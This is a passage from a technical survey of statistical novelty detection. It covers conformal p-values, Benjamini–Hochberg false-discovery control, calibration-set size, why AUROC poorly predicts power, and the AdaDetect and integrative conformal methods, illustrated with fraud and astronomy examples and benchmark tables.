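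A user can measure this rule's false-alarm rate on held-out reference data but cannot use the same data to confirm that the gap exists. Assuming a gap may be reasonable for images of unrelated objects, given a suitable measure of distance, but the assumption is false for the thief buying groceries.

*GradPCA* avoids the problem by redefining a novel input as one that falls in a region where the reference distribution has zero probability. This suits a user who wants to know when a classifier's answers are unreliable. Under this definition the gang's payments are not novel, so the definition does little to help the bank detect them.

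Zhang and colleagues also doubt that overlap explains the best-known failures. Models trained to estimate the probability of clothing photographs from the Fashion-MNIST data set often give higher probabilities to handwritten digits from MNIST than to the clothing. Zhang and colleagues think it more plausible that the models are wrong about the digits than that the digits lie in a high-probability region of the clothing distribution, as some researchers had concluded. They would not expect any number of draws from a distribution of clothing photographs to include a handwritten 7.

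They tested this with PixelCNN++, a neural network that estimates the probability of an image. They trained it in the usual way and then with an extra penalty for giving digits a high probability.

| Training | Average log-likelihood of held-out clothing (higher is better) | AUROC against digits |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | −1,550 | 0.097 |
| With a penalty for digits | −1,562 | 1.000 |

The usual model fits clothing slightly better, but it gives a random digit a higher novelty score than a random item of clothing less than 10% of the time. The second model separates the two almost perfectly. The network can therefore do this task, and the theorems do not explain the usual model's failure. But a user with only clothing images would have chosen the usual model, and conformal p-values computed from it would have been valid. Nobody designed the digits to defeat the detector, so novel inputs can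 go undetected even when they are not the worst case.

A small error in the model can cause this. Zhang and colleagues imagine a million equally likely ordinary inputs and 10,000 novel ones. If a model moves 1% of the total probability from the ordinary inputs to the novel ones, each novel input becomes more probable than any ordinary one, while the average log-likelihood of ordinary data drops only from −13.8155 to −13.8255.

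*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) makes a related criticism of detectors built on classifiers. These detectors measure how uncertain the classifier is about the label, or how far its internal features are from those of the training data, neither of which is the same as novelty. For example, a classifier can be confident about a kind of object absent from its training data, or uncertain about a familiar object because the photograph is blurred.

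The theorems rule out a guarantee of detecting every kind of novelty, but a particular detector may still have excellent power against a particular kind. Ordinary inputs do not contain the information needed to determine how well it will perform.

### What an extra premise buys

Examples of novelty are the most direct source of this information. Suppose the bank has 300 payments confirmed as one kind of fraud, none of which it used to train the score or choose the threshold. The detector flags all 300 at a fixed threshold. If its true miss rate for this kind of fraud were q, and the cases were independent, the probability of no misses would be (1 − q)^300. This is 5% when q is about 1%, so the bank can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most about 1%. With three misses, the limit would be about 2.6%. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the bank would need about 3,000 cases without a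 miss.

The rank argument behind conformal p-values also works with novel inputs in place of inliers. If the bank sets the threshold at the lowest of the 300 fraud scores, the next fraud case of the same kind will score below it with probability at most 1/301. This probability is an average over possible samples of 300. The false-alarm rate at that threshold could be anywhere from 0 to 1.

Both results apply only to future cases that are exchangeable with the 300. They don't cover other kinds of fraud, or the same kind after the criminals change their methods. If the 300 payments came from three stolen cards, they may be little more informative than three independent cases. The sample may also favour fraud that is easy to detect, because someone had to notice each case to confirm it. If the detector itself found all 300, it would have no misses among them whatever its true miss rate.

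The limit also applies to a fixed threshold, but the BH threshold changes with the batch. A kind of fraud that always has a p-value below 0.01 will often go unflagged in a large batch where BH requires 0.0001. To measure BH's power, the bank would have to add known fraud cases to realistic batches and count how many of them BH flags.

Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2022), in *PAC Guarantees and Effective Algorithms for Detecting Novel Categories*, replace labelled novelty with two other things: an unlabelled sample that contains some novel inputs, and an upper limit on their share. Let F₀, F₁ and F be the proportions of inliers, novel inputs and mixed inputs that score at or below some level. If a share π of the mixed sample is novel, then F = (1 − π)F₀ + πF₁, so

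F₁ = (F − (1 − π)F₀)/π.

The user can estimate F and F₀ from the two samples, work out F₁, and choose a threshold that 95% of novel inputs exceed. If the user doesn't know π, an upper limit on it also works, provided novel inputs tend to score higher than inliers. Blanchard and colleagues showed that the user cannot get such a limit from the data alone, so it has to come from knowledge of the application.

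The method needs a lot of data when novelty is rare. By Liu and colleagues' formula, when the method aims for a 5% miss rate, it needs about 315,000 inputs in each sample to keep the actual rate below 10% with 95% confidence if 10% of the mixed sample is novel. If only 2% is novel, it needs about 8.6 million in each. Their simulations suggest that considerably fewer inputs would be enough.

The guarantee covers only future novel inputs from the same distribution as those in the mixed sample, and it does not limit false alarms. On six standard data sets, with the threshold set to miss about 5% of novel inputs, the false-alarm rate ranged from 0.06% to 85%. Overestimating the share of novel inputs by at most one percentage point raised the false-alarm rate by as much as 25 points.

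### What an unflagged set may contain

Suppose a batch of 1,000 inputs contains 20 novel ones, and the detector has a power of 10%. On average it flags two of the novel inputs and misses 18. If it raises no false alarms, 998 inputs remain unflagged, and 1.8% of them are novel, compared with 2% of the full batch.

Over 98% of the unflagged inputs are ordinary, but this is almost entirely because novel inputs were rare to begin with. The same would be true of a detector that never raised an alarm.

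An investigator cannot tell from the alarms alone whether the detector missed any novel inputs. If it raises two alarms and the investigator confirms both, the false discovery proportion is zero, whether those were the only novel inputs in the batch or the detector missed others. Hennhöfer and Preisach note that power is not directly observable in deployment because the user does not know which inputs are novel.

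If a person can recognise novelty on inspection, an investigator can estimate how many novel inputs were missed by having some of the unflagged inputs checked. A random sample of 300 from the 998 would contain about five of the 18 missed inputs on average. If the sample contained no novel inputs, the investigator could conclude with 95% confidence that at most eight remained among the unflagged inputs.

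## What determines how much novelty is caught

Hennhöfer and Preisach divide the path from an input to an alarm into three stages: the score, the calibration ranks and the BH threshold. Any stage can miss a novel input, such as a fraudulent payment, and no later stage can recover it.

Suppose a fraudulent payment scores higher than 99.8% of legitimate payments. The share of legitimate payments that score higher than it, u, is then 0.002. If the bank knew the distribution of legitimate scores, u would be the payment's exact p-value. For a given payment, u depends only on the scoring function. A worse scoring function might give the same payment u = 0.3, and more calibration data would then only bring its conformal p-value closer to 0.3, so the payment would still look ordinary.

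The bank has to estimate u by counting. With 1,000 calibration payments, the number that outscore this one is binomial with mean nu = 2, so the p-value averages about 0.003. It varies a lot, though. With probability 13.5% no calibration payment scores higher and the p-value is the minimum, 0.001. With probability 5% at least five do, and it is about 0.006 or more. The standard deviation of the p-value is roughly 1/√(nu) of u, or 70% here. (Novel inputs that have slipped into the calibration set also push p-values up, as *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) explains, because they tend to have high scores.)

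In a batch of 1,000 payments with α = 0.10, the bank catches a payment with a p-value of 0.003 if BH flags at least 29 others with it, and misses the payment otherwise.

### The shortest list BH can return

No conformal p-value is below 1/(n + 1), and the BH limit for a list of k inputs is αk/m. BH can therefore flag exactly k inputs only if

k ≥ m/(α(n + 1)).

With n = m = 1,000 and α = 0.10, the right-hand side is 9.99, so BH flags either no inputs or at least ten. Suppose every novel input outscores every inlier. If the batch contains ten novel inputs, they all have the minimum p-value of 1/1,001, and BH always flags all ten, so the power is 1. If the batch contains five, Hennhöfer and Preisach calculate a power of 0.031.

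BH can detect the five novel inputs only if at least ten inputs have the minimum p-value, so at least five of the 995 inliers in the batch must also outscore the whole calibration set. The batch has almost as many inliers as the calibration set, so each of the five highest inlier scores across both groups is about equally likely to come from either one. The chance that all five come from the batch is therefore close to (1/2)^5, or 1/32. When this happens, BH finds every novel input, but at least half of the inputs it flags are inliers.

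The figure of 0.031 is a ceiling for every score, because no score can do better than perfect separation. More calibration data eventually removes the ceiling, but the improvement comes in jumps. With five novel inputs in 1,000, the ceiling falls from 0.031 to 0.024 as n goes from 1,000 to 1,100, because the shortest list still has ten entries and inliers reach the minimum p-value less often. At n = 1,998 the ceiling is 0.333. One more calibration input reduces the shortest list from six entries to five and raises the ceiling to 1.

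Breaking ties at random allows p-values below 1/(n + 1), but it is a poor solution. A perfectly separated input would have a smoothed p-value below 0.0001, the limit for a single alarm, only about one time in ten, and which of the five fell below it would depend on the random draw.

If a share π of the batch is novel, then k = πm, and the condition for the novel inputs to fill a list by themselves becomes n + 1 ≥ 1/(απ), which does not depend on the batch size. At α = 0.10, this requires 199 calibration inputs if 5% of the batch is novel, 999 if 1% is, and 9,999 if 0.1% is.

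### How many calibration inputs are enough

Being able to return a list is a weak requirement. A user would like to know how large n must be for conformal BH to find about as many novel inputs as BH would with exact p-values. Mary and Roquain found that the boundary is near

n ≈ m/(αk),

where k is the number of detectable novel inputs. Roughly, this means that BH with exact p-values, run at half the target, would very probably find at least k of them. The formula resembles the one for the shortest list because the reasoning is similar. If exact BH would flag k inputs, its threshold is at least αk/m, and the calibration set must be fine enough to resolve p-values of that size.

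For a batch of 1,000 at α = 0.10, the boundary is 10,000 calibration inputs if only one novel input is detectable and 20 if 500 are. Mary and Roquain simulated batches of 1,000 at α = 0.20. The rule predicted that power would approach its full value at about n = 20 when half the inputs were novel and at about n = 625 when ten were, and the simulated curves agreed. In the galaxy search described earlier, m was 3.3 million and α was 0.20. Mary and Roquain guessed that at least 50 galaxies were fairly detectable, which puts the boundary at 330,000 reference values. The astronomers had 2.3 million, so they probably missed very few additional galaxies by not knowing the noise distribution.

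The proofs require a much larger nk/m than the simulations suggest is needed. At α = 0.10, conformal BH provably finds at least as many novel inputs as exact BH at 0.09, with probability about three in four, once nk/m reaches about 21,000. The rule of thumb puts the boundary at nk/m = 10. The theorems establish how the boundary depends on n, m and k, but the evidence for its actual position comes from simulations.

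Mary and Roquain proved that when n is much smaller than m, no procedure can in general manage with less calibration data. The proof compares two situations that the data can hardly distinguish. As an illustration, suppose a bank has 100 calibration payments and a batch of 10,000, ten of which have enormous scores. In the first situation, one legitimate payment in 1,000 has such a score, so the ten are ordinary. In the second, no legitimate payment does, so all ten are novel. The calibration set contains no enormous scores in the second situation, and about 90% of the time it contains none in the first either. A procedure that flags the ten breaks its FDR limit in the first situation, while one that doesn't flag them misses every novel payment in the second. BH with exact p-values would make the correct decision in both situations.

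This is a worst case over all distributions, and conformal BH needs far less calibration data when many novel inputs are detectable. The constants are again loose, so at α = 0.10 the theorem is informative only when n is below about m/650. The theorem also assumes a fixed score, so it does not rule out gains from a better one.

Marandon and colleagues recommend a calibration set as large as the batch when there are enough reference data. By the rule of thumb, this is enough at α = 0.10 if about ten novel inputs are detectable. Someone who doesn't know how many to expect would need m/α calibration points, where m is the batch size.

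### Why AUROC is a poor guide to power

AUROC is the chance that a random novel input outscores a random inlier. A random inlier outscores a given novel input with probability u, so AUROC equals 1 minus the average of u over novel inputs. An AUROC of 0.9 means that the average u is 0.1.

If BH flags about as many inputs as there are novel ones, its threshold is near απ, which is 0.005 at α = 0.10 and 5% prevalence. An input with a u of 0.1 is then far from being flagged. Power depends on how many novel inputs have a u of about 0.005 or less, which is how many the score detects at a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. The average u among novel inputs is a poor guide to that number.

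Hennhöfer and Preisach simulated pairs of scores with the same AUROC. In each pair, nearly all novel inputs are moderately unusual under one score, while under the other many are extremely unusual and a few are quite ordinary. The table gives the power for n = m = 1,000, 5% prevalence and α = 0.10, and the share of novel inputs with u ≤ 0.005, which follows from the distributions they used.

| Score | AUROC | Novel inputs with u ≤ 0.005 | Power |
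|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all moderately unusual | 0.9 | 4.4% | 0.0002 |
| Many extremely unusual | 0.9 | 55.5% | 0.495 |
| Nearly all moderately unusual | 0.8 | 2.0% | 0.0001 |
| Many extremely unusual | 0.8 | 26.6% | 0.096 |

Two scores with the same AUROC of 0.9 have powers of 0.0002 and 0.495. The gap remains with exact p-values (0.001 and 0.523), so a lack of calibration data does not explain it. A score with an AUROC of 0.8 can also be hundreds of times as powerful as one with an AUROC of 0.9.

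FPR95, here the share of inliers flagged when the threshold catches 95% of novel inputs, is even worse. For the two scores with an AUROC of 0.9, it is 28% for the useless score and 63% for the useful one, so it ranks the useless score as better. Catching 95% of novel inputs with the useful score requires flagging the few that look ordinary, which a user of BH would never attempt. AUROC and FPR95 are nevertheless the metrics that benchmarks report, according to *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026).

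The likelihood ratio, which is the density of novel inputs divided by the density of inliers, is the best score at every false-alarm rate, so the choice of metric would not matter for it. Marandon and colleagues proved a corresponding result for procedures that limit the expected number of false alarms divided by the expected number of alarms. Computing the likelihood ratio requires the distribution of novel inputs, which reference data do not provide.

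### The enrichment condition

How much better than chance must a score be in the tail? Let G(t) be the share of novel inputs with u ≤ t. The corresponding share of inliers is t. In a very large batch with exact p-values, the share of all inputs with p-values of at most t is then

(1 − π)t + πG(t).

BH can use t as its threshold if t divided by this share is at most α, because that ratio is its estimate of the proportion of false alarms. The condition is

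(1 − π)t + πG(t) ≥ t/α,

and subtracting (1 − π)t from both sides and dividing by πt gives

G(t)/t ≥ 1 + (1/α − 1)/π.

The left-hand side is the enrichment of the tail, or how many times more likely a novel input is than an inlier to fall in the tail. At α = 0.10, the right-hand side is 19 if half the inputs are novel, 91 if 10% are, 181 if 5% are and 901 if 1% are.

G(t) cannot exceed 1, so at 5% prevalence the condition can hold only at thresholds below 1/181, or about 0.55%. The score's behavior at higher false-alarm rates is therefore irrelevant. For the weak score with an AUROC of 0.9, the enrichment never exceeds 9 at any threshold, far below the required 181. That would be too low even in a batch made up entirely of novel inputs, where the condition requires 10.

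Chi (2007), in *On the performance of FDR control*, worked out what BH does when the condition fails at every threshold. As the batch grows, the number of novel inputs found stays bounded while the number present grows without limit, so the power falls to zero. Each combination of score and prevalence therefore has a critical value of α below which this happens. For the weak score at 5% prevalence, Chi's formula gives a critical value of 0.71, so a user would need an FDR target of over 70% to find a steady share of the novel inputs.

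BH still raises occasional alarms at a lower target α. Chi showed that, among batches with at least one alarm, the average share of alarms that are false approaches a value that does not depend on α, about 68% for this score. Lowering α from 0.10 to 0.01 would therefore make batches with alarms rarer, but the alarms would be no more trustworthy.

A critical value exists whenever the likelihood ratio stays bounded as scores become more extreme, and Chi showed that it does for ordinary t-tests. If novel scores follow the inlier scores' normal distribution shifted upwards, the ratio grows without limit, so the condition always holds somewhere in the tail, but the threshold where it holds may be so small that few novel inputs lie beyond it.

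### Luck in the calibration set

The enrichment condition describes averages, and a single calibration set can be far from average. Sharing a calibration set inflates the variance in Fisher's test by a factor of about 1 + m/n. *Asymptotics for conformal inference* (Gazin, 2024) shows that, in large samples, the same factor applies to the variance of the share of inliers with p-values below a given threshold. When n = m, the variance doubles.

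Hennhöfer and Preisach measured the effect on power in simulations like those described earlier, with normally distributed scores, n = m = 1,000 and α = 0.10.

| Prevalence | AUROC | Chance of finding any | Chance of finding at least half | Mean power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.99 | 68.3% | 63.7% | 0.431 |
| 2% | 0.95 | 10.0% | 2.2% | 0.041 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 12.8% | 12.8% | 0.101 |
| 1% | 0.95 | 1.8% | 1.2% | 0.009 |
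| 0.5% | 0.99 | 1.6% | 1.5% | 0.013 |
| 0.5% | 0.95 | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.003 |

At an AUROC of 0.99 and 2% prevalence, mean power was 0.431, but it varied widely across calibration sets, from 0.096 at the 10th percentile to 0.705 at the 90th. Two banks with the same detector, the same number of calibration payments and the same kind of fraud could therefore have very different results, with one catching about 10% of the fraud and the other about 70%, month after month.

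The difference between calibration sets comes from their few highest scores. When these scores are low, BH flags more inputs, both novel and ordinary, so the sets that catch the most novelty also tend to produce too many false alarms. Calibration-conditional p-values guard against such sets but have less power.

At 1% prevalence, BH usually finds either most of the novel inputs in a batch or none of them, because the batch contains ten novel inputs and the shortest nonempty list BH can return has ten entries. The detector finds nothing in 87% of batches, so a mean power of 0.101 does not mean that it picks up one novel input in each batch.

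More calibration data increases power only until the score becomes the limiting factor. With an AUROC of 0.99, 0.5% prevalence and n = 2,500, the five novel inputs are enough to fill a list by themselves, yet the power is 0.180. Exact p-values would raise it to 0.445, so a larger calibration set would help considerably. With a slightly weaker score (AUROC 0.983), 2% prevalence and n = 10,000, the power is 0.467, and exact p-values would raise it only to 0.475.

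### The same p-value in different batches

To isolate the effect of the batch, Hennhöfer and Preisach kept one novel input and the calibration set fixed and changed only the other inputs. The AUROC was 0.99, n was 2,500 and α was 0.10.

| Batch size | Novel inputs in the batch | Chance that BH flags the fixed input |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 | 0.745 |
| 250 | 1 | 0.447 |
| 250 | 10 | 0.699 |

In the batch of 25, the limit for a single alarm is 0.004, so BH flags the input even if nine calibration inputs score higher. In the batch of 250, the limit is 0.0004, and one higher calibration score prevents an alarm unless other inputs also have small p-values. Adding nine more novel inputs to the larger batch provides those small p-values and recovers most of the lost detections.

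A bank could use this to catch more fraud by splitting its payments into smaller batches, but it would also get more false alarms. A batch containing only inliers has up to a 10% chance of raising an alarm. Ten such batches of 25 would therefore produce up to one batch with false alarms on average, compared with up to 0.1 for a single batch of 250. The FDR guarantee also requires the bank to decide how to form batches before looking at the p-values. It would no longer apply if the bank tried several divisions and kept the one with the most alarms.

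### Eight real data sets

Researchers can make simulated scores as good or as bad as they like, so Hennhöfer and Preisach repeated the comparisons on the eight ADBench data sets mentioned earlier. They used the same three detectors, which gave 24 combinations of data set and detector. Isolation Forest measures how quickly random splits separate an input from the rest. iNNE is a related method based on nearest neighbours. HBOS scores an input by how rare its values are in histograms of the reference data.

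For each combination, they split the data ten times, each time training the detector on a quarter of the inliers and keeping separate inliers for calibration and testing. The main comparison again used batches of 100 with five novel inputs and α = 0.10, but varied the calibration set from 100 to 2,000 inputs. They had chosen data sets on which the detectors worked reasonably well in a preliminary check, because calibration makes no difference where the score fails completely. So the results are probably better than randomly chosen data sets would give.

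The table shows the detector with the highest AUROC on each data set. "Tail recall" is the share of novel inputs that score above 99.5% of inliers.

| Data set | Detector | AUROC | Tail recall | Power, n = 100 | Power, n = 250 | Power, n = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | iNNE | 0.998 | 0.978 | 0.008 | 0.722 | 0.958 |
| PageBlocks | iNNE | 0.971 | 0.359 | 0.004 | 0.102 | 0.250 |
| Pendigits | Isolation Forest | 0.970 | 0.206 | 0.000 | 0.039 | 0.042 |
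| Annthyroid | iNNE | 0.939 | 0.252 | 0.010 | 0.036 | 0.121 |
| Mammography | Isolation Forest | 0.884 | 0.178 | 0.000 | 0.025 | 0.094 |
| Satellite | HBOS | 0.867 | 0.423 | 0.000 | 0.095 | 0.335 |
| Magic Gamma | iNNE | 0.779 | 0.212 | 0.000 | 0.030 | 0.134 |
| Campaign | HBOS | 0.773 | 0.070 | 0.000 | 0.007 | 0.026 |

With 100 calibration inputs, the shortest possible list has ten entries but the batch has only five novel inputs, so even a perfect score has a power of 0.026. A nearly perfect detector on Shuttle therefore finds almost nothing. With 250 calibration inputs, the maximum power rises to 1. The three detectors on Shuttle then reach powers between 0.72 and 0.93, but none of the other 21 combinations of detector and dataset exceeds 0.118.

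At n = 2,000, the score is the main limit on power. Power is still below 0.15 for 17 of the 24 combinations, and doubling the calibration set from 1,000 to 2,000 never changed it by more than 0.033. Changing the detector could have a much larger effect. On PageBlocks, replacing HBOS with iNNE raised power from 0.032 to 0.250.

Across the 24 combinations, power had a rank correlation of 0.43 with AUROC and 0.92 with tail recall. Pendigits, for example, has a higher AUROC than Satellite (0.970 against 0.867) but much lower power (0.042 against 0.335). The enrichment condition explains why even a fairly high tail recall gives low power. At 5% prevalence and a threshold of 0.005, it requires a recall of 181 × 0.005, or about 90%, which only Shuttle achieves. On the other datasets, BH needs either a stricter threshold, where recall is lower, or a favourable batch.

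Batch size also had a large effect. With one novel input per batch and 2,000 calibration inputs, the median chance of finding it fell from 0.33 in batches of ten to 0.09 in batches of 100 with iNNE, and from 0.22 to 0.04 with HBOS.

The study used eight tables of numerical data, so it cannot show what power to expect on images or text. Some of the samples were also small, and Pendigits had only 125 novel inputs for testing. The study is more useful for showing that the same low power can have different causes, which call for different remedies.

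### Checks with and without labelled novelties

A user can check for the calibration limit before training anything, because the shortest possible list depends only on n, m and α. In the earlier example, with 999 calibration inputs and batches of 10,000, the shortest list has 100 entries, so a bank that expects about 20 fraudulent payments per batch would never get an alarm from the fraud alone. The bank would need at least 4,999 calibration payments for 20 perfectly detected frauds to raise an alarm.

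The bank can also calculate the ceiling on power for any assumed number of novel inputs. With a perfect score, power depends only on how the inliers' scores interleave with the calibration scores, and every order is equally likely. If the ceiling is too low, no detector can raise it, so the bank must enlarge the calibration set, change the batches or accept a higher α. A high ceiling shows that the design allows high power, but the bank's detector may not reach it.

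Choosing a good detector without labelled novelties is much harder. In *A Large-scale Study on Unsupervised Outlier Model Selection*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2021) tested seven strategies that use only the unlabelled data and the detectors' scores. On 39 tasks with 297 candidate models, none was practically useful. The models they selected were only about as good as a state-of-the-art detector with randomly chosen settings. *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection* (2025) still calls the benefit of such methods limited, and suggests choosing a detector by its performance on labelled data sets with the same type of anomaly and data.

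Newer results on detecting faulty machines by their sound are more encouraging. *Can We Predict kNN-Based Anomalous Sound Detection Performance from Embedding-Space Geometry?* (2026) compared 208 candidate systems. Selecting a system by the variance of its inlier scores improved performance by 2.4 percentage points over a random choice, and selecting one using real anomalies from related machines improved it by 3.6 points. Some methods that used pseudo-anomalies (stand-ins for real faults) did better still on the evaluation data. This suggests that reference data can help choose a detector when the stand-ins resemble the real novelties. But the study related its predictions to average AUROC, so a system chosen this way could still have poor tail recall.

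Measuring tail recall requires labelled novelties and many inliers. With 2,000 held-out inliers, only about ten score above the 99.5th percentile, so the position of that threshold is uncertain. The most direct check is to mix labelled novelties into realistic batches at the expected prevalence, run the whole procedure and count how many of the novelties BH flags. This check is worth repeating with several calibration sets, because one could give a power of 0.1 and another 0.7, and then again with the set the bank finally deploys.

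## Learning the score from the test batch or from known novelties

Reference data contain no novel inputs, so a score trained on them alone cannot be tailored to the ways novel inputs differ from ordinary ones. A detector can lose most of its power as a result. Suppose a bank records 100 features of each payment, and among legitimate payments each feature follows an independent standard normal distribution. A gang's payments differ only in that one feature is shifted up by four standard deviations. A natural score is the sum of the squares of all 100 features. At a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, this score detects about 8% of the gang's payments, while a score equal to the shifted feature would detect about 92%.

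The bank could learn which feature matters from records of past fraud or from the test batch, which contains some of the gang's payments without labels. Either source can improve the score while keeping the limit on the FDR, but only if the bank uses it correctly.

### What a score may learn from the batch

The bank would lose the guarantee if it trained a classifier to tell calibration payments from test payments and used its output as the score. A flexible classifier would memorise which set each payment belonged to, so every test payment would score higher than every calibration payment and get the minimum p-value.

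Marandon and colleagues give a condition that prevents this. Divide the data into a training part, which contains only reference inputs, and a pool, which contains the calibration inputs and the test inputs. The score function g may use the training part in any way. It may also use the pool, provided that shuffling the pool would not change the function:

g(z; training part, pool) = g(z; training part, shuffled pool) for every input z.

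The function can therefore depend on which payments are in the pool, but not on which of them are test payments.

The contents of the pool determine the function. If the reference inputs and the test inliers are exchangeable given the novel inputs, each of them is as likely to be in the calibration set as any other. Their scores are then exchangeable too, so the earlier results for conformal BH, including the one for Storey's correction, still apply.

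The condition is easy to break by accident. Suppose an astronomer scores each star by how far its colours are from the average colours of the calibration stars. Shuffling the pool would change that average, so the score breaks the condition. Because the calibration stars helped determine the average, they lie slightly closer to it than new ordinary stars do, which makes the new stars' p-values too small. Marandon and colleagues describe a score of this kind as close to current practice. Averaging over the training stars, or over the whole pool, would satisfy the condition.

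### AdaDetect

Marandon and colleagues' own method, AdaDetect, learns the score by training a classifier on a slightly odd task:

1. Split the reference data at random into a training part and a calibration set.
2. Pool the calibration set with the test batch.
3. Train a classifier to tell the training part from the pool.
4. Score each input in the pool by the classifier's estimate of the probability that it belongs to the pool.
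5. Compute conformal p-values by ranking the test scores against the calibration scores, and apply BH.

Novel inputs occur only in the pool, so a good classifier gives them higher scores than inliers.

The method can catch the gang described earlier, which adds 20 grocery purchases in one small town to a batch of 1,000 legitimate payments that already contains one such purchase. If the calibration set of 1,000 also contains one, the pool has 22 such purchases among 2,020 payments, about 11 times the normal share of 0.1%. A classifier that learns this pattern gives all 22 the highest score. The 21 in the batch then each have a p-value of 2/1,001, or 0.0020, which is below the BH limit of 0.0021 for a list of 21 at α = 0.10. BH flags all 21, of which 20 are fraudulent.

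About a quarter of calibration sets would contain two or more of these purchases, and BH would then flag none of them. The classifier also has to distinguish the right town from many others where purchases are slightly more common in the pool by chance.

A poor classifier cannot push the FDR above its limit. If it learns nothing, the scores are arbitrary but still exchangeable. If it memorises the data perfectly, it gives every input in the pool a score of 1, so every p-value is 1 and BH raises no alarms. Milder overfitting raises the scores of calibration inputs and test inliers alike. This protection is an advantage over methods that estimate the distributions of inliers and novel inputs and use them to calculate how likely each input is to be an inlier. In Marandon and colleagues' simulations, two such methods substantially exceeded the FDR target when the data had many dimensions, even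 though one of them assumed the correct family of distributions.

AdaDetect has practical drawbacks. The user must train a new classifier for every batch. The calibration-conditional p-values described earlier can't be used in their usual form, because they need a score that does not depend on the calibration set. The result also depends on the random split, so an analyst could try several splits and report the best one. A later version based on e-values addresses this problem.

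### Why the ideal classifier gives the best ranking

Most of the training pool consists of inliers, but they do not change the order in which an ideal classifier ranks the inputs.

Let f0 be the density of inliers, f1 the average density of the novel inputs, and γ = m1/(n + m) the share of the pool that is novel. The density of the pool is (1 − γ)f0 + γf1, and the density of the training part is f0. Their ratio is

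1 − γ + γ × f1/f0,

which rises whenever f1/f0 rises. A classifier that minimises the usual cross-entropy loss, with unlimited data and flexibility, outputs an increasing function of this ratio. It therefore ranks inputs by the likelihood ratio f1/f0, the best possible ranking, without anyone knowing γ.

With finite data, γ matters a great deal. If the training part has 4,000 inputs, the calibration set 1,000 and the batch 1,000, of which 100 are novel, then γ is 5%. The ideal output is 0.63 for an input 50 times as likely under f1 as under f0, and 0.32 for one that is never novel. If only 20 inputs in the batch are novel, γ falls to 1% and the outputs are 0.43 and 0.33. The order is the same, but the difference is now small enough for errors in training to hide it.

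More calibration data can therefore reduce power. A larger calibration set makes the p-values more precise, but it also makes novel inputs a smaller share of the pool. In one of Marandon and colleagues' simulations, power first rose and then fell as the calibration set grew.

Their theory guarantees nearly optimal power only when the share of novel inputs in the batch is well above √(V/m), where m is the batch size and V is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, a measure of the classifier's flexibility. For a linear rule on nine features, V is 10, so in a batch of 1,000 the guarantee requires a share well above 10%. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and some experiments succeeded with far fewer novel inputs.

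### How much power AdaDetect gains

Marandon and colleagues compared AdaDetect with scores trained only on inliers, using batches of 1,000, the sample sizes above and α = 0.10. The table gives the average power over 100 runs for an isolation forest trained on inliers and for AdaDetect with a random forest, a classifier that averages many decision trees.

| Data set | Isolation forest, 10% novel | AdaDetect, 10% novel | Isolation forest, 2% novel | AdaDetect, 2% novel |
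|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 0.45 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Credit card | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| KDDCup99 (network intrusions) | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.13 | 0.98 |
| Mammography | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Musk (molecules) | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| MNIST (handwritten 9s among 4s) | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The gains are large on the first four data sets. On Musk and MNIST, which have many more features, the results depend heavily on the choice of classifier. With 10% novel inputs, a support vector machine raised the power to 0.40 on Musk and 0.52 on MNIST. This does not quite fit the theory, because support vector machines minimise the hinge loss, whose ideal solution does not rank inputs by the likelihood ratio.

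AdaDetect reached a power of 0.93 on MNIST when its classifier was a convolutional neural network, the standard kind for images. The same type of network reached only 0.03 when trained on 4s alone, so most of the difference probably comes from training with the unlabelled 9s. AdaDetect's power with this network fell to 0.01 when the share of 9s dropped from 10% to 2%, and it was only 0.02 in batches of 200 with 10% novel inputs. Both of these settings have 20 novel images, which seems to be too few for the network to learn from.

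The average FDP stayed at or below the target in all these comparisons. In an extra experiment with only 500 reference inputs, a version that fits normal distributions had an average FDP of 0.23 on Mammography, above the theoretical limit of 0.09. The standard error is about 0.04, so the excess is unlikely to be due to chance. Marandon and colleagues do not discuss this result. One possible cause is tied scores, which the theorem excludes.

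In simulations with normally distributed data, the version that fits normal distributions performed close to the ideal score with up to 100 features. With 500 features, it became erratic, while the random forest still did well. The random forest also clearly performed better when the data were not normal.

The last test used the Sloan Digital Sky Survey, with 92,658 ordinary stars and 483 whose brightness varies. Each star is described by four colour measurements, in which the two groups overlap. With α = 0.05 and batches of 100 stars, half of them variable, AdaDetect with a random forest found more variable stars than any other method tested. A score based on distance from the average ordinary star found substantially fewer, and a method based on estimated densities without conformal p-values found none. Half is an unusually high share of novelties. With few variable stars, a version of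 AdaDetect based on density estimates lost power as the reference sample grew, because of the dilution described above.

A user who is unsure which classifier will work can use AdaDetect to choose one. The user holds back some of the training part as a trial calibration set, treats the whole pool as a trial batch, and runs each candidate on this trial problem. The candidate that raises the most alarms becomes the score. Shuffling the pool does not change the number of alarms, so the choice satisfies the invariance condition. Marandon and colleagues recommend including a simple one-class score among the candidates, since it may do better when novelties are rare.

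### Using known novelties

A bank usually also has records of confirmed fraud. It can train a classifier to separate these from legitimate payments and use the output as the score. The conformal p-values remain valid because the calibration payments are still legitimate and not used in training. But classifiers often do badly when one class has few examples and each example has many features. In that case, a score trained on legitimate payments alone can have more power.

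Liang, Sesia and Sun (2022), in *Integrative conformal p-values for powerful out-of-distribution testing with labeled outliers*, avoid having to choose between the two approaches. Their basic method works as follows:

1. Train one score on inliers, and use it to compute an ordinary conformal p-value u0 for the new input.
2. Train a second score on known outliers, and use it to compute a similar p-value u1 for the opposite hypothesis, that the input belongs with the known outliers.
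3. Compute the ratio r = u0/u1, which is small for an input that looks unlike the inliers and like the known outliers.
4. Compute the same ratio for every calibration inlier, and report (1 + the number of calibration ratios at or below r)/(n + 1).

The ratio is not a valid p-value, because u0 and u1 depend on each other. Step 4 produces a valid one by treating the ratio as a new score. Each calibration ratio is computed by swapping that calibration input with the new input, so if the new input is an inlier, its ratio is exchangeable with the calibration ratios. The p-value is valid wherever the known outliers come from, even if future outliers are nothing like them.

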